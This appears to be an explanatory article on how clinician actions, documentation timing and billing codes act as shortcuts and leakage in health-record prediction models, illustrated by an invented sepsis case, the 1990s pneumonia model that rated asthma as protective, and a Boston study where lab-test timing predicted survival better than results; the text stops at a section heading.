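# Clinician behaviour and documentation as shortcuts in health-record prediction models

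## What a hospital record contains and how a risk model learns from it

A clinical risk model is a program that uses a patient's hospital record to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as dying during the stay or developing sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. Developers train these models on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records of patients' care, which include orders, results, drugs, notes and billing codes. Only some of this information is a measurement of the patient's body. Much of the rest exists because a nurse or doctor suspected something, did something or had to document it afterwards. Information that comes from what staff did or decided, such as ordering a test, is called a process-of-care signal.

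Clinicians' actions and notes can predict outcomes well because staff act on what they see in the patient. A model that relies on them may still be useless at the bedside if it must score the patient before anyone has acted, and it may fail once staff begin to act differently.

### One stay, entry by entry

In this invented example, a 68-year-old woman with asthma comes to a hospital's emergency department on a Tuesday morning with a cough, a fever and some confusion. She has pneumonia and sepsis, and she recovers.

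| Time | Entry | Who made it | Why | When a program could read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 08:52 | Arrival: age, sex, insurer | Registration clerk | To open a file and a bill | 08:52 |
| Tue 09:05 | Triage: "cough, fever", 38.9 °C, heart rate 118 | Triage nurse | To decide how long she can wait | 09:09, when the nurse saves the form |
| Tue 09:31 | Order for lactate and blood cultures | Emergency physician | Suspicion of sepsis | 09:31 |
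| Tue 09:48 | Blood drawn | Nurse | To carry out the order | 09:48 |
| Tue 10:36 | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L, which is high | Laboratory technician | To answer the physician | 10:36 |
| Tue 10:44 | Antibiotic ordered | Emergency physician | To treat before the cultures grow | 10:44 |
| Tue 11:10 | Antibiotic given | Nurse | To carry out the order | 11:10, when the nurse scans the drug |
| Tue 11:25 | Note begun: "confused since last night, likely sepsis" | Emergency physician | To inform the ward team | 16:50, when the physician signs |
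| Thu 14:20 | Final culture result | Microbiology laboratory | To name the bacterium | Thu 14:20 |
| Sat 11:00 | Discharge, with a summary of the stay | Ward physician | To hand over her care | Sat 18:15, when the physician signs |
| Next Wed | Codes for pneumonia, sepsis and asthma | Hospital coder | To bill the insurer | Next Wed |

Clinical recognition, when staff first suspect the condition, happens at 09:31 or slightly earlier. Researchers usually have to infer this time from the first related order, as here, because nobody records a suspicion when it first arises. Almost everything below the 09:31 row in the table follows from the physician's suspicion.

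The first and last columns also differ in places. The lactate value describes her blood at 09:48, but no one could read it until 10:36. The note remained unsigned for over five hours. A researcher who uses the time of the event instead of the time of availability will give a model information that it could not have had at that point.

Real databases keep only some of these times. The database that comes up most often in this field is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public, de-identified database from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 431,231 hospital stays between 2008 and 2019. The later version 3.0 has 546,028, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database in ordinary language. To protect privacy, the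 curators shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events.

For each bedside measurement, MIMIC records both the time the value applies to and the time staff validated it. It also records drug orders separately from administration, which nurses document by scanning the patient's wristband and the medication, though the hospital introduced that system only between 2014 and 2016. Laboratories typically send clinicians interim results while a culture grows, but Johnson and colleagues note that the database has only the final interpretation. If our patient were in MIMIC, we couldn't tell from it what her doctors knew about the culture on Wednesday.

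Later cases depend on the last row of the table, which lists ICD codes. These are standard diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Those for type 2 diabetes, for example, begin with E11 in the current American edition, ICD-10-CM, which replaced ICD-9-CM on October 1, 2015. Researchers started using the codes because they were already available in machine-readable form for billing. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* credits the US Medicare programme with much of the push, and adds that doubts about accuracy arose as soon as researchers began to use the codes. In MIMIC, trained staff assign up to 39 diagnoses to a stay after reviewing the signed notes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals can revise codes during an admission and finalize them only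 after discharge. MIMIC keeps the final set with no log of the changes, so our patient's sepsis code applies to her stay as a whole and can't be tied to a particular hour.

### From stays to a training table

To train a model, a developer turns thousands of hospital stays into rows. Each row needs a prediction time, when the model issues its score, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The remaining columns are the inputs, which may contain only data available at the prediction time. Here are rows for the invented patient at two possible prediction times and for a man with a broken wrist.

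| Stay and prediction time | Temperature | Heart rate | Lactate | Antibiotic ordered | Label: sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 09:15 | 38.9 | 118 | not ordered | no | yes |
| Woman, 12:00 | 38.9 | 118 | 3.1 | yes | yes |
| Man, 12:00 | 36.8 | 84 | not ordered | no | no |

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in use, gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

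score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × heart rate + b₃ × (1 if someone has ordered an antibiotic, otherwise 0).

Fitting adjusts the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis. Suppose fitting on the noon rows alone gives b₃ = 3. An antibiotic order then multiplies a patient's predicted odds of sepsis by e³, or about 20, regardless of her temperature. This may describe the noon rows accurately, because doctors order antibiotics for patients they believe have an infection.

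If the same model runs at 09:15, the patient's antibiotic column is 0 because no doctor has seen her yet. The model treats this 0 as it would at noon, when a 0 usually meant that a doctor had seen the patient and judged treatment unnecessary. Her risk score is therefore too low during the one hour when a warning might have made a difference.

### How developers score a model

Of ten other invented patients, three develop sepsis. The model gives these three patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The seven without sepsis get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

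AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model scores three patients with sepsis at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and also scores seven patients without sepsis. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it makes 21 pairs. The patient at 0.9 outscores all seven patients without sepsis, the patient at 0.7 outscores six and the patient at 0.4 outscores five. The model ranks 18 of the 21 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.86.

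An alarm also needs a threshold. If the hospital flags everyone at 0.5 or above, it flags four patients, two of whom have sepsis. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome, here 50%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here two of three, or 67%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted chances and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients who score 0.2 will turn out to have sepsis. Ten patients are too few to check this at each score, but comparing the sum of their scores with the number of sepsis cases gives a rough check. The scores add up to 4.2 and only three patients had sepsis, so the model overestimates risk overall. Halving every score would reduce the sum to 2.1, which is too low, but the AUROC would stay at 0.86 because the patients would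 keep the same order.

When the outcome is rare, a model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose there were 70 patients without sepsis instead of seven, with the same mix of scores. AUROC and sensitivity would stay the same, but the alarm would flag 22 patients to find two with sepsis, a PPV of 9%, and the scores would add up to 24 expected cases when only three occurred.

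These calculations compare scores with labels and do not take into account when each score was produced. An AUROC of 0.86 therefore does not show whether the model achieved it at noon from antibiotic orders or at 09:15 from a temperature and a pulse.

### The record as an indirect measure of the patient

The best-known account of why hospital data behave this way is George Hripcsak and David Albers's *Next-generation phenotyping of electronic health records* (2012), a paper on phenotyping, the task of working out from records which patients have which condition. They argued that the record reflects complex processes besides the patient's physiological state, and that researchers should study it as an object in its own right. In a line quoted in Timmerman Report's *Why learning from electronic health records is so appealing and so hard* (2020), they warned that an EHR shows the patient's body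 only indirectly, because what it captures is how staff record care, including the noise and feedback loops in that work.

*Electronic Health Records–Based Phenotyping*, a chapter by Richesson, Wiley and colleagues in a textbook on clinical trials, describes how clinicians perceive the patient, interpret what they perceive, and record some of it. Information can be lost or changed at each step. Our patient was confused when she walked in at 08:52. The triage nurse wrote down the cough and the fever, but the confusion entered the readable record only when the physician signed the note at 16:50. A program that searched her file at noon would have found no mention of confusion and could not have distinguished her from a patient with a clear head.

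The purpose of an entry also affects what it contains. According to *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century*, an American College of Physicians position paper by Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, clinicians first wrote notes to track a patient's condition and to tell colleagues what they had done and thought, and other parties later added their own requirements. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) observe in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the billing code for an office visit may reflect reimbursement policy more than the reason the patient came. Richesson and colleagues add that the clinician's experience, the available equipment and the patient's insurance also influence the record, but acknowledge that the size of each effect is largely unknown.

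Testing, diagnosis and treatment feed back into one another. A high lactate leads to an antibiotic, closer observation and further tests, and each of these adds entries to the record, so patients who worry clinicians usually have longer records. But Hripcsak and Albers describe emergency patients who died before anyone had entered their symptoms. Apart from the recorded death, their records could look like those of people with little wrong with them.

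Agniel and colleagues call this view the healthcare process model. They argue that the effects of process carry a good deal of information and so are not noise. Random errors tend to average out as data accumulate, but a doctor's habit of ordering lactate for patients who look ill is systematic, so a model trained on more data will only learn it more firmly.

### Four mechanisms in the same stay

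Writers on this subject often conflate four different things. Treatment that changes the outcome and informative presence are real patterns that cause harm only when used for the wrong purpose. Inputs recorded after the outcome are an error in the training table. Labels that are themselves clinical decisions are harder to classify, but the fault is mostly that the developer gives the column a misleading name.

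Treatment can change the outcome that a model learns to predict. If the label is death in hospital instead of sepsis, our patient's row combines a fever, a racing heart and a high lactate with survival, and the antibiotic she received at 11:10 may well be the reason she survived. From many such rows, a model learns that patients like her usually live, which is true in a hospital that treats them promptly. The data are correct, and the score is a fair estimate of how she will do under usual care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whether she could safely go home. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) classes this as application to the wrong question, and includes in that category the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective.

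Informative presence means that the fact or timing of a measurement carries information about the patient, whatever the result. For example, even if the lactate ordered at 09:31 had come back normal, our patient would still have differed from the man with the broken wrist, because a physician had looked at her and thought of sepsis. Lasko and colleagues write this as P(O | S = 1) ≠ P(O | S = 0), where O is the quantity and S is 1 if someone decided to measure it. The lactate levels in a hospital's records are therefore not a representative sample of the levels in its patients.

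Whether a model should use a lactate order depends on who reads the score. A manager who wants to know at noon how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need by evening can reasonably use it. The physician who placed the order learns nothing from an alarm that it triggers. If the hospital begins to measure lactate in everyone on arrival, the order will no longer distinguish one patient from another, and the weight the model gave it will be wrong. This is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

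Using inputs recorded after the outcome is the most obvious of the four faults. Thursday's culture result, Saturday's discharge summary and the following Wednesday's codes all help show whether our patient had sepsis on Tuesday, but none of them existed then. The error was made by whoever copied the codes into a row with a prediction time of 09:15, not by the coder. The general term is label leakage, which means that a model's inputs include information about the outcome that would not be available, or would not be useful, when the prediction is needed.

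Leakage can also arise from how a developer chooses which part of each hospital stay to include. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which stays with sepsis are included from admission to onset, while stays without it are included from admission to discharge. Events typical of the last days in hospital, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records without sepsis, and the model can use them to distinguish the two groups.

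The words "or not be useful" in the definition also cover some data recorded before the label. Suppose the developer dates our patient's sepsis to the note at 11:25. The antibiotic order at 10:44 is earlier, so it passes a simple check of chronology, but it almost reveals the diagnosis. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual advice, a "no time machine rule", is not enough. Even her fever and fast pulse, which are measurements of the body, pose a milder form of the problem. The sepsis may have been obvious for hours by the time a label appears in the record, and a correct prediction at that stage is worth little.

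No instrument measures sepsis directly, so the developer has to take the label, the "yes" in the last column of the training table, from elsewhere in the record. It might come from the billing code, the physician's note, or the combination of a culture order and an antibiotic order. Each of these records a person's judgement. Agniel and colleagues give the parallel case of diabetes, where the date on the code is the day of diagnosis, though the disease may have begun long before.

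If the developer chooses the two orders, the model learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for suspected infection, and it may do this very well. The column is an accurate record of orders, but it contains errors when the developer labels it "sepsis", because some patients received antibiotics they didn't need and others had sepsis that nobody noticed. The training table counts the unnoticed patients as healthy, so a model isn't penalized for missing them, even though they are the patients for whom a hospital would most want an alarm.

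A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but does not hold, or is not useful, where the model is used. Models tend to learn shortcuts because these patterns reduce training error as well as any other pattern does and are often easier to find. This tendency is called shortcut learning. The noon model's reliance on antibiotic orders is a shortcut if the hospital wants a warning at 09:15.

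Lasko and colleagues dislike the accusation of cheating that tends to come with the word "shortcut". A fitting procedure receives only inputs and labels, so it cannot tell disease from paperwork. They add that human experts also use information about process: a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why. This is a fair defence of the algorithm and a reason not to remove every trace of clinical behaviour from the inputs by default. But the radiologist works after the film has been ordered and adds a reading of it for the person who ordered it, whereas an early-warning model has to be useful before anyone has placed an order.

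## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The best-known example of treatment hiding risk comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and more comfortable for people with mild disease. One of their programs learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have turned away people who needed hospital care.

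### A database of inpatients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia whom 78 American hospitals had discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models predicted death in hospital within 60 days from 46 inputs that clinicians had chosen, including age, asthma, respiration rate and blood tests. The models performed similarly. Among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

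One of the eight was a rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it in more detail. The learner produces rules such as "if age is below 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk", which a doctor can read and, if necessary, delete. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients rated low-risk to die, so the researchers penalized the program 30 times as heavily for rating a patient who died as low-risk as for rating a survivor as high-risk. The resulting rules rated 1,521 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died. With equal penalties, the program rated nearly everyone as low-risk and was right 90% of the time instead of 45%, because about nine in ten patients survived.

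The database contained no one treated at home, so, as Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged, any model built from it had learned to predict who would die in hospital. Cooper and colleagues assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They wrote that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide the right data but would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

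Some of the input values may not have been available when the physician decided where to treat the patient. Ambrosino and colleagues describe the inputs as findings that an emergency physician typically has at that point, but according to Cooper and colleagues, the values are the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital. A blood pressure that collapsed on the second day would help a model predict death, though no physician could have known about it when making the decision.

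### Why the project set the neural network aside

Another of the eight models was a neural network, which passes weighted sums of the inputs through non-linear functions. It had about 600 weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them how the network treats asthma. Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project as a graduate student, described what happened next in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and other new collaborators.

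The researchers write that on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x). Their explanation is that hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern. The researchers could delete the rule and change the regression's weight on asthma from negative to positive.

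The project's researchers also knew several ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what else in the network might need correcting. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network may have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and would recommend sending these women home.

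Accounts of this decision often mention that the network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match results from a different dataset, not the one with 14,199 inpatients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used 2,287 patients from five institutions, including some treated at home. Their label, "dire outcome", meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. With 1,601 training patients, the best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774.

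With only 1,200 training patients, however, the same network scored 0.866 and logistic regression 0.828. Logistic regression did worse with more data, and the authors suggest that its variable-selection procedure may be the cause. A rule learner reached 0.851 with the full training set. On the 14,199 inpatients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at about 0.02. The project probably gave up much less accuracy than the usual comparison implies.

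### A model that doctors can read and edit

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They fitted a generalized additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability p that the patient dies, and g converts it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline and xⱼ is the patient's value for input j. In an additive model each fⱼ can be a curve of any shape, which the software learns from the data, whereas in logistic regression an input's contribution is always a straight line. Another version of the model added terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

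The basic model adds up the contributions of its inputs, so one graph can show an input's entire effect. The graph for body temperature plots the contribution to the log odds of death against temperature. The contribution is low from 36 °C to 40 °C and climbs steeply above 40.5 °C, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point. One point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so it would raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. The graph for asthma has two heights, one for patients with asthma and a higher one for patients without it.

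A doctor who distrusts a graph can flatten it to zero or redraw it without retraining the model. Each graph is centred so that its average over the training patients is zero, so flattening one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

The additive model had an AUROC of 0.854, or 0.858 with the pairs. Logistic regression had 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are harder to read, had 0.846 and 0.849. Some of the gap between logistic regression and the additive model comes from the inputs, because medical experts had cut continuous measurements such as age into ranges for the regression. The version with pairs lost about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

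The graphs showed the asthma effect again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain, and the authors suspect that these two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care. They note that the 1990s project had not recognized either pattern, even though its rules and regression weights were readable. Evidently, people can read a model and still miss such a pattern if it doesn't strike them as strange.

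The model also gives a lower risk to patients with a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Most patients have this value. Caruana and colleagues interpret the lower risk as a sign that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy, which would be a case of informative presence. But Cooper and colleagues explain that the database stores a zero both when the result was normal and when the medical record didn't mention one. The data can't support the interpretation on their own, because the zeros include patients with healthy kidneys, who would be expected to survive more often whatever their doctors ordered.

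### Risk under usual care and risk at home

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a hospital sends most pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and most others to an ordinary ward. The last column shows what would happen if the hospital sent everyone home, which it never does.

| Group | In intensive care | On an ordinary ward | Deaths under usual care | Deaths if all went home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
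| 1,000 with asthma | 900 patients, 45 die (5%) | 100 patients, 15 die (15%) | 60 (6%) | 300 (30%) |
| 1,000 without asthma | 100 patients, 2 die (2%) | 900 patients, 108 die (12%) | 110 (11%) | 160 (16%) |

Patients with asthma do worse than the others whether they are treated in intensive care, on the ward or at home. They still die less often overall because nine in ten of them receive the better treatment. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would give asthma a weight of −0.66, the difference in log odds between death rates of 6% with asthma and 11% without. For the decision to send someone home, the correct weight would be +0.81, because the death rates at home are 30% with asthma and 16% without.

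Statisticians write the first quantity as P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y for patients with features X. It includes the effect of the care such patients usually receive. The second is P(Y under no admission | X), the probability that the same patients would have the outcome if nobody admitted them. An ordinary prediction model estimates the first, but the Pittsburgh researchers needed the second. Their assumption about low-risk patients was, in effect, that when the first is very small, the second is too. This assumption fails for the patients with asthma in the example.

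More data of the same kind would not fix the error. With 1,000 asthma patients, the estimate of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin would shrink to about 0.15 points, but the estimate would still be close to 6% because the data would still include no patients at home. In the real project, Cooper and colleagues found that the neural network's error hardly fell beyond about 3,000 training patients.

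Testing the model on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem either, since those patients received the same care. A model that predicted the 30% risk asthma patients would face at home would score worse on such a test than one that predicted 6%. Caruana writes in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that models are rewarded with high accuracy for predicting the wrong things.

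Whether 6% is a mistake depends on what the hospital or insurer wants to know. Caruana (2017), in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, considers the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before it is used for hospital admissions. This seems right for an insurer that wants to estimate how many of its hospitalized members will die, as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. The judgement would not extend to members with pneumonia who stay at home, because none of them are in the data. It also would not hold for costs, since an asthma patient who survives after a week in intensive care may be among the most expensive.

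### How much of the story has evidence behind it

The pattern is well supported. The additive model also showed it in the 14,199 inpatients, even after allowing for age, other diseases and laboratory results. The evidence for the original discovery comes from Caruana's later accounts, because neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor the 1997 evaluation prints an asthma rule.

The explanation is weaker, because Caruana and colleagues say that intensive care lowered the death rate among asthma patients but report no comparison that would test this. The 46 inputs do not include where in the hospital the patient was treated. With that information, researchers could compare patients with and without asthma separately in intensive care and on the wards, as in the table above. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a patient without asthma usually has to be very ill to enter intensive care.

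Other explanations fit the same data. Caruana also noted in his 2017 slides that people with asthma often go to a doctor sooner, and early care-seeking comes up in an interview with him in the North Carolina Medical Journal. People who already watch their breathing may well notice pneumonia earlier. The use of inpatients only could also explain the result. If doctors admit asthma patients with mild pneumonia but send home equally ill people without asthma, the asthma patients in the database will be less sick on average, and more of them will survive even if their treatment is no better.

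These explanations have different consequences for deciding whether to admit a patient. If intensive care saved the asthma patients, sending them home would be very dangerous. If they came in earlier, some of their lower risk was already present when they arrived, and home treatment might be safe for more of them than the intensive-care explanation suggests. If doctors had a lower threshold for admitting them, the asthma term mostly reflects which patients were included in the database. All of these could be true at once, and the published results do not separate them. The 2015 paper's statement that asthma patients have "much higher risk" if not hospitalized is medically plausible, but the paper gives no data for it.

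The claim that the neural network learned the asthma pattern is an inference from the rule learner. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern because the rule learner had found it. In the 2017 slides, "certainly" became "probably". The inference is reasonable because the network in the 1997 evaluation received all 46 inputs and the same labels as the rule learner. Researchers could have checked it without understanding the network's weights, by switching the asthma input from no to yes for each test patient and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The 2015 paper does not report such a check. The decision to set the network aside doesn't depend on the result, because the researchers mainly feared patterns they had not thought to look for.

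In the 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, still favoured a neural network and estimated that its advice could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how those patients would have done at home, and assumed that the outcomes would have been the same.

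Some evidence supports that assumption for low-risk patients as a group. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) also used data from 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. Cooper and colleagues report that the rule predicted deaths well in the 2,287 patients of the later dataset, which included people treated at home. They also cite a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But clinicians in that trial could overrule the model, and an average over all patients could hide a small group for whom the advice was bad.

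### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest repair is to delete asthma from the inputs and retrain the model. This works only if no remaining input can stand in for asthma, and the pneumonia data also include wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other diseases. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of the patients with asthma wheeze and 10% of the others do, and that wheezing has no effect of its own. The death rate is then 6.6% among patients who wheeze and 10.1% among those who don't. The retrained model will learn that wheezing is protective, and a doctor may find this harder to trace to its cause.

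For this reason Caruana advises keeping potentially offending features in the model during training. The full effect can then collect in the asthma term, where a doctor can see and remove it. Flattening that term after training therefore differs from removing the input beforehand, even though both leave the model without an asthma effect. The effect may not collect entirely in that term, however. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs reflect correlations, and that adding or removing one input can change the graphs of others.

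Someone who edits the term must also choose its new value. Setting it to zero means assuming that asthma makes no difference to the risk at home, which is wrong by 0.81 in the example. A positive value may be closer to the truth, but an expert has to supply it because it can't be estimated from inpatients. The 2015 paper mentions relabelling every asthma patient in the training data as a death, which would raise the predicted risk, but objects that this confuses care with death. Training without any asthma patients would avoid the false pattern but leave the model with no information about how asthma affects risk.

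A more serious limitation is that experts tend to notice a term only when its direction is wrong. Suppose very low blood pressure would add 1.5 points to the log odds of death at home, but prompt treatment in hospital reduces this to 0.5. The graph still shows low blood pressure as dangerous, so no one is likely to correct it, and the model will underestimate the risk of sending such a patient home. Treatment probably weakens many more risk factors than it reverses. Because editing corrects only the reversals, the edited model still mostly predicts risk under usual care.

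The alternative is to estimate the risk under a stated treatment from the start. Cooper and colleagues were already planning this in 1997, with models that would predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment. If A is the place of treatment, the simplest version replaces the unknown quantity with one that researchers can observe:

P(Y under home treatment | X) = P(Y | A = home, X).

The developer uses the outcomes of patients who went home to predict what would happen to similar patients if they went home. This requires three assumptions. First, "home treatment" must mean much the same thing for everyone, which rules out grouping a patient who has daily nurse visits with one who has only antibiotics. Second, some patients of every relevant kind must have gone home. Third, among patients with the same recorded features, those whom doctors sent home must be no healthier or sicker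 than those they admitted.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. A doctor may admit one of two patients with otherwise identical charts because that patient looks worse or lives alone. A developer can adjust for these reasons if they are in the record. If they are missing, home treatment will look safer than it is, because the patients sent home were already at lower risk.

The second assumption fails wherever doctors treat every patient with a condition the same way. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. Its records cannot show what would have happened to those patients without it. The pneumonia data have a similar gap for asthma patients if doctors always admit them.

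Even the 2005 data, which included people treated at home, contain few of the patients who matter most, those whom doctors sent home but who would have been admitted under the network's predictions. Only 18 of the 280 test patients sent home were in this group, and three of the 18 had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues also used home or hospital care as an extra quantity for the network to predict during training, so its main output was still the risk under whatever care a patient usually received, not the risk for a stated place of treatment.

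A trial can avoid some of these assumptions. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested randomly assigning clinicians to receive the model's advice or not, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Clinicians could still admit anyone they were worried about, which makes the design easier to justify than sending patients home at random. The trial would show whether the advice helps patients on average, but asthma patients would need a separate analysis, with enough of them to detect a difference in deaths.

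## Laboratory tests whose timing predicted survival better than their results

Nobody could use the pneumonia data to separate what a blood urea nitrogen result showed about a patient from what the decision to order the test showed. Agniel and colleagues had data that allowed this, and for each of 272 common laboratory tests they compared how well the result and the time of the order predicted survival. For tests where either one helped predict survival, the time of the order was usually the better predictor.

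### Separate models for the result and the order

The study covers 669,452 patients aged 89 or under who visited Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston at least once between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009. The researchers call this three-year survival, although they had no dates of death and follow-up was closer to four years for patients last seen in the summer of 2005. They included every test with a numeric result that at least 1,000 patients had in the final year, except HIV tests.

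For each patient and test, they picked one result from that year at random and looked up the previous one, if any, as far back as 2001. This gave about 8.9 million observations.

The first analysis used neither the tests' results nor their times. For each test, a logistic regression predicted survival from age, sex, race and whether the patient's record contained the test. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), patients with the test had significantly different odds of death from patients without it, even after correction for the number of comparisons. The odds were higher for 211 tests and lower for 22. The 22 include cholesterol tests and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. People who come in for screening may be healthier than average, so a test order is not always a sign of illness.

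The second analysis used additive models of the kind that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. Every model included age, sex and race. One version added the test result and whether the laboratory had marked it as high or low. Another added the hour and weekday of the order. If the patient had an earlier test of the same kind, the first version also included its result, and the second included its timing and the number of hours between the two tests. A third version used all of these variables.

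The researchers built these two-test models for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of the 210, neither the result nor the timing improved on age, sex and race, so it matters little which of the two was more accurate. Timing was more accurate than the result for 118 of the remaining 174 tests (68%).

| Most accurate model | Tests where timing beat the result | Tests where the result beat timing |
|---|---|---|
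| Result and timing together | 97 | 30 |
| Only one of the two | 21 | 26 |
| Age, sex and race alone | 15 | 21 |

The 118 tests are 56% of all 210. For 127 tests (top row), the best model used both kinds of information, so the study does not show that laboratory results are useless for predicting survival.

Much of the advantage of timing comes from the interval between tests. In the two-test models, the interval was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the value of the result (56) and the hour of the day (47). In models of 248 tests that used no earlier test, and so had no interval, the value and the hour were the best single predictor about equally often (106 and 104 tests).

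Timing predicted survival better than the result for white blood cells, creatinine, potassium and glucose. Tests whose result predicted better included lactate, total cholesterol and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors may order lactate and troponin when they already suspect something serious, which would make the order less useful for telling tested patients apart and the result more useful. This doesn't explain why the result also predicted better for total cholesterol.

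### A normal white blood cell count at 4 am

A normal white blood cell count is about 4,000 to 10,000 cells per microlitre. Bone marrow failure and some cancer treatments can lower it, and infection, inflammation and leukaemia can raise it. Of the 669,452 patients, 227,505 had the test in the final year. Of those tested, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole group, which implies a survival rate of about 96.1% among untested patients. Tested patients were older on average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times those of untested patients.

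The result predicted survival in the expected direction. Survival was 94.3% among patients with a normal count, 86.7% among those with a low count and 87.9% among those with a high count.

The hour of the order could outweigh this difference. Of patients with a normal result at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low result at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high result at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. A normal count rules out some problems, but the patient still has whatever led to a blood test at that hour.

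The other two timing variables show the same pattern. Patients with a normal count on a Sunday survived about as often (87.8%) as patients with a low (87.4%) or high (88.8%) count on a Wednesday. Survival was only 78.9% among patients who had a normal count less than a day after a previous test. Among patients who had gone at least a year without the test, it was 97.4% for those with a low count and 95.3% for those with a high one.

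In October 2018, the BMJ published a correction to the study's graph of survival by hour. Agniel and colleagues state that the vertical axis should have run from 0.6 to 1.0. The printed axis ran from 0 to 1, so anyone who read survival off the curve would have seen a night-time dip two and a half times too deep. The correction changes none of the percentages above.

### What the hour stands for

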